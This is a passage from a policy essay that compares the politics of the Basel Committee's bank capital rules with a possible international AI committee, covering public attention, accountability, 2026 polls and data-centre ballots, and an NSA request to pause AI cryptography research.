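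There is little evidence that many voters came to care about capital requirements, so business winning after the issue drew more public attention may not contradict Culpepper's theory. The subject of the attention also mattered. In 2008 people were angry about paying for bank rescues, while the 2023 advertisements told them that regulation would cost them money. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) cites a similar case from Switzerland, where united business associations convinced voters that an inheritance tax would destroy small firms.

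A committee therefore cannot count on low public attention. An industry has no reason to advertise if it gets what it wants in private, but a committee that wants rules costing large companies a lot should expect them to take the dispute to the public.

### Unelected officials and contested choices

Even if a committee worked perfectly in private, people could still object that it had no right to decide. Bank capital rules affect who can borrow and at what price. In the American trial of Basel II, banks needed much less capital for home mortgages and more for credit cards. A change like this favours homeowners over people who rely on credit cards, and voters had no direct say in it.

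Barr and Miller take the objection seriously. They describe a club of central bankers whose independence from politicians helps keep monetary policy stable but raises concerns about their accountability for both interest rates and bank rules. They quote a member of Congress who called the Basel process "dangerous" and a former regulator who called it a "runaway train". They also accept that setting capital standards involves value judgements that expertise cannot settle.

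Barr and Miller reply that the process became more open after 1988, and that governments need to look at the international and national stages together. The Committee received more than 200 comments on its first Basel II paper, 259 on the second and 187 on the third. It changed the draft on several points that commenters raised, though Barr and Miller cannot tell how much the comments contributed. American agencies then asked for views on the positions they should take in Basel as well as on how to apply the accord at home. Congress, which had authorised the agencies in 1983 to negotiate, held hearings during the talks. The agencies also disagreed openly with one another, so outsiders could see some of the arguments.

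The national stage did reach more people. Barr and Miller found only one community group among the 259 comments sent to Basel, but more than 25 among the 125 sent to American regulators in 2003. Many of these groups worried about how the rules would affect investments in poor neighbourhoods.

This answers only part of the objection. Most of the comments still came from the financial industry, and Barr and Miller themselves call congressional hearings a rather weak form of control. Voters also could not see what their regulators had argued for inside the Committee. According to the 2023 chapter on the Committee's survival, this lack of openness gave large banks disproportionate influence. The reply is weakest for the many non-member countries that adopted the accord, although the Committee did consult some of their supervisors.

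Michael Barr's own experience later tested the argument. As the Fed's vice chair for supervision, he led the work on the 2023 proposal, and public consultation, which he had praised in 2006 as a real check, helped to stop it. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026) reports that he was the only Fed governor to vote against the replacement in March 2026, and that he said it fell below the Basel standard in more than 20 places. National rule-making can hold an international committee to account, but the people who use it most may be those who want weaker rules.

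### AI has the public's attention

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Bank capital would be unlikely to cause this much public concern in an ordinary year.

The local ballots of 3 November are better evidence than polls, because the concerns people report to pollsters may differ from the ones they vote on. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres in ten states, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. But Capital B, a news organisation, found that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes show that people will act against something AI companies are building near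 their homes, but they are little evidence of whether the same people would follow a dispute over how to test a model.

President Trump's statements show how hard it would be to keep an American position steady. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He announced an AI task force on 4 October. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, the day he and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails", he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

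An American official on an AI committee would have struggled to know which of these statements to follow. The Fed's representatives in Basel work for an independent agency, but the American AI safety institute is part of the Commerce Department, whose head answers to the president. An independent regulator would help, though probably less than in banking, because presidents are more likely to interfere with an agency when voters care about its work.

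Public attention could also make it harder for governments to agree. After 2008, voters in most countries with large banks were angry about similar things. But in a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A government whose voters mainly want the benefits of AI will find it harder to accept strict rules that another government's voters demand.

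### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found and said these posed no immediate threat to the public.

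This was an attempt to manage a dangerous ability quietly. The subject was technical, and only two companies and a few officials had to agree. Discretion was also justified, because publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Even so, newspapers soon reported the request.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They might have refused to pause even if the request had stayed private, so it is impossible to say what difference the publicity made. But they now had to explain themselves to customers and foreign governments as well as the NSA.

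The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but should not slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Foreign governments also have reason to worry that the NSA, which protects American communications but intercepts foreign ones, could benefit from knowing about a weakness before they do. A bank supervisor who asks for discretion about a failing bank rarely has such an obvious conflict of interest.

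The request was secret, but many people already cared about its subject. The Basel Committee, by contrast, has mostly made its drafts public, and few people have read them. Secrecy is a poor substitute for low public attention because one leak can end it and it gives people a reason to suspect whatever was agreed.

### Obscure details of a famous subject

Supporters of an AI committee can reply that the details may stay obscure even if AI is famous. Few voters will ask whether a tester should give a model one attempt or ten to break into a simulated network, although that choice can determine whether the model looks dangerous. Culpepper's 2021 article gives this reply some support. It describes how Ireland's understandings with American technology companies, including favourable taxes, lasted through decades of political upheaval and a financial crisis.

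The reply is probably right about most of the technical work. Officials from several countries can compare tests without much public interest, as the AI safety institutes already do. But it also brings back Culpepper's problem. If voters demand an AI law and then ignore the choice of tests, developers will have the most influence over that choice, which determines how strict the law is. Something similar happened with the EU's hedge fund law, where public attention secured a law and lobbyists worked on its clauses.

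A company that dislikes a detail of a rule can also draw public attention to it. Banks had to buy advertising time during a football game to do this, whereas large AI developers can reach hundreds of millions of people through their own products. If a committee's test delayed a popular model, the developer could tell its users which officials to blame.

The companies may not all be on the same side, however. Once it was clear that Britain would impose structural reforms on its large banks after the crisis, each bank began lobbying over its own problems, according to research by Scott James that Culpepper cites. AI developers could divide in the same way, for example if a rule on downloadable models hurt some companies and helped their competitors. Officials would then hear more than one expert view, even if the public paid little attention.

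A committee could also keep its discussions confidential for a limited time. The Fed publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, so officials can speak freely but must still answer for what they said. Five years would be too long for AI, because the models under discussion would be out of date by then. An AI committee could publish each member's position a year after a decision and withhold only the details that would help someone misuse a model. Voters and researchers could then check whether officials had simply defended their own countries' companies, without waiting for a leak.
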